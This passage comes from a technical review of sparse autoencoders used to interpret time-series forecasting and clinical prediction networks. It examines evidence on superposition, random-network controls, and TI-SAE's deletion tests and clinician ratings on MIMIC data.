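Mishra also argues that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on periodic patterns. The feature labels come from correlations with known properties of artificial series, and 82.8% of all features got no label. At block 11, 1,024 features were labelled "upward level shift" and fewer than ten "downward level shift", which is odd if the model detects abrupt changes in general. Counting features also doesn't measure how much the forecast depends on them.

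Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, make the better comparison. Their autoencoder for PatchTST, a forecasting transformer, has one dictionary shared by all variables and a smaller one for each variable. They compared forecasts made after removing a feature with forecasts from the full reconstruction, and paired each feature with a control that was active about as often. Removing shared features that tracked the slope of the series shifted forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing their controls. For features of a single variable, the ratio ranged from 1.06 to 2.97. They tested only a few selected features, and they describe the result as a measure of sensitivity inside the model.

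### Is there superposition to undo?

If a network's features don't overlap, a large dictionary has nothing to separate. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) tested for overlap in a one-layer PatchTST, which forecast about as well as the published three-layer version on several, but not all, of the standard benchmarks. The autoencoders' dictionaries had 0.5, 1 or 4 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. If many features overlapped, the largest dictionary should have preserved the forecasts much better than the smallest. Across eight benchmarks, the average difference in forecast error was 0.214%. Amplifying the ten most active features fivefold shifted the forecasts by about 0.031 on standardised data.

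Good evidence supports the narrow conclusion that a network can do well on these benchmarks without strong superposition in the layer tested, though two of the supporting arguments are weaker.

- **The layer.** The study examined the widest layer, where there is most room for features to stay apart. It treats the absence of superposition there as informative about the whole network, but a narrower layer would have been a harder test.
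- **The size of the shift.** A shift of 0.031 sounds negligible, but on the weather data, at the shortest horizon, the shift was 0.029 and the model's average absolute error was 0.199. That is a change of about 15% of the typical error.

The result doesn't contradict the Chronos study, because the two models differ enormously in size. But it suggests that analysts should check whether a small sensor classifier needs an autoencoder before training one. Yıldırım expects medical recordings such as ECGs to need richer representations, but did not test any such recordings.

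### Readable features from random networks

Readable features are weak evidence that a network learned them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the trained and random networks got similar scores for how well a short description predicted when they were active. But features from random networks mostly responded to single words or a few words, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers.

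In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead. Versions with directions fixed at random, or held close to random starting values, scored close to fully trained ones on readability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial activations with known features, three of four designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth, which keeps the k largest entries as in the Chronos study, recovered 43%.

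These experiments used language models and artificial data, but the same problem could easily arise with sensor data. An untrained filter responds strongly to the tall QRS complex, so an autoencoder trained on an untrained network's activations could produce a neat "QRS feature". Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the network would show which features come from training. Neither Kalnāre and colleagues nor Mishra reports this control.

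### A dictionary of clinical patterns

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an autoencoder (TI-SAE) whose features refer to a few clinical variables during limited periods. It has two stages, and the network under study stays fixed in both.

The first stage learns the dictionary. It arranges the network's activations in a table of 48 hours by about 135 variables. Each of the 1,280 features reads from at most five variables and writes to at most three. For each patient, a small network places four bell-shaped windows, or "islands", on each feature's activity:

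g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the centre of the window and σ is its width. The method keeps 128 windows per patient, sets the features outside them to zero and rebuilds the activations.

The second stage trains a selector to choose the windows that drive a prediction. The selector assigns the windows continuous weights that add up to 64. Training rewards it when the selected windows alone reproduce the network's output and the remaining windows give less support to the predicted class. The selector also receives the network's summary of the patient, which largely determines the prediction, so it could learn to pick windows according to the label. This is the leakage problem that affects trained mask generators.

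The experiments used intensive-care records from MIMIC-III (28,626 stays) and MIMIC-IV (46,140). The tasks were to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days. The five networks were a transformer that sorts measurements into bins, a pretrained version of it, and three published designs called HyMaTE, BAT and STraTS.

### A lead that depends on the replacement

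Yeo and colleagues compared TI-SAE with attribution methods by removing the top-ranked 10% to 50% of measurements and averaging the change in the prediction. This is a deletion test, and its result again depends on what replaces the removed measurements. Each cell of the table gives TI-SAE's score first and the best competing score second. Higher scores are better.

| Network | Nearest reading in time | Measurement deleted | Median of the variable |
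|---|---|---|---|
| Binned transformer | 0.086, 0.063 | 0.197, 0.191 | 0.092, 0.100 |
| Pretrained version | 0.076, 0.054 | 0.071, 0.069 | 0.071, 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097, 0.062 | 0.118, 0.143 | 0.099, 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043, 0.037 | 0.074, 0.100 | 0.038, 0.071 |
| STraTS | 0.016, 0.071 | 0.067, 0.252 | 0.015, 0.106 |

TI-SAE's headline result is in the first column, where it leads on four of the five networks. It leads on two when the test deletes measurements and on one, by 0.001, when the test inserts medians. Yeo and colleagues prefer to replace a measurement with the nearest reading because this is more realistic. That is a fair reason, but a blood pressure that stays low for two days would still be low after the replacement.

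On STraTS, gradient methods clearly won in the first column, where Temporal Saliency Rescaling scored 0.071 and Integrated Gradients 0.067. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the way STraTS mixes variables, which doesn't keep each variable's information in its own place as TI-SAE requires. If they are right, TI-SAE suits only some networks, and a user should check that a network meets this requirement before relying on TI-SAE's dictionary.

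Removing the limits on which variables a feature can use lowered these scores by 58% to 75%, but removing the windows that give the method its name changed them very little. The windows mainly make the features easier to read.

### What the clinicians rated

A language model wrote labels for the features, such as "Vasopressor-Dependent Hyperlactatemia", which means a state of shock with high lactate in the blood. Four clinicians rated 30 of these labels from 1 to 5, and their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40. They agreed only modestly on individual labels, with weighted kappas between 0.11 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some objected that a label named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the variables couldn't distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

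The clinicians saw the same information as the language model: the feature's three main variables, its association with death and the records of up to ten patients. Their ratings therefore measure how plausible the labels are, not whether the network uses the concepts. In a separate comparison of written explanations, a language-model judge preferred those based on TI-SAE to those based on Integrated Gradients by 33 to 15 for reasoning in terms of concepts. TI-SAE lost its clear advantage when the experimenters removed the labels.

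A removal test on 500 patients gives more direct evidence. Removing the 26 features that the selector ranked highest changed the predicted risk of death by 0.170, while removing selected features in random order changed it by 0.099. The ranking therefore carries information about the network's output, whatever the features are called.

### Features of the network or of the data

Retraining TI-SAE on the same network with different random starting values gives a partly different dictionary. Among the best-matching pairs of features, 77% shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 78% to 88% for dictionaries from different networks. The groups of variables therefore seem to reflect which measurements go together in the patients' records more than how any one network works.

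Which patients activate a feature depends more on the network. The correlation between matched features' activity was 0.41 between two dictionaries of the same network and 0.11 to 0.25 between dictionaries of different networks. Even 0.41 is low for identifying the concepts the network uses, because two equally valid runs can disagree about which patients show a concept.

The reconstruction is also incomplete. The average cosine similarity between the rebuilt and the original activations was 0.83 to 0.91, depending on the network. A single vector with similarity in that range would have 17% to 31% of its squared length outside the direction of its reconstruction. As with TimeX++, omitting a faint signal such as the hum adds little to a loss based on squared error. Running the network on the rebuilt activations, with every feature left on, would show whether the dictionary has missed evidence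 that changes the label.
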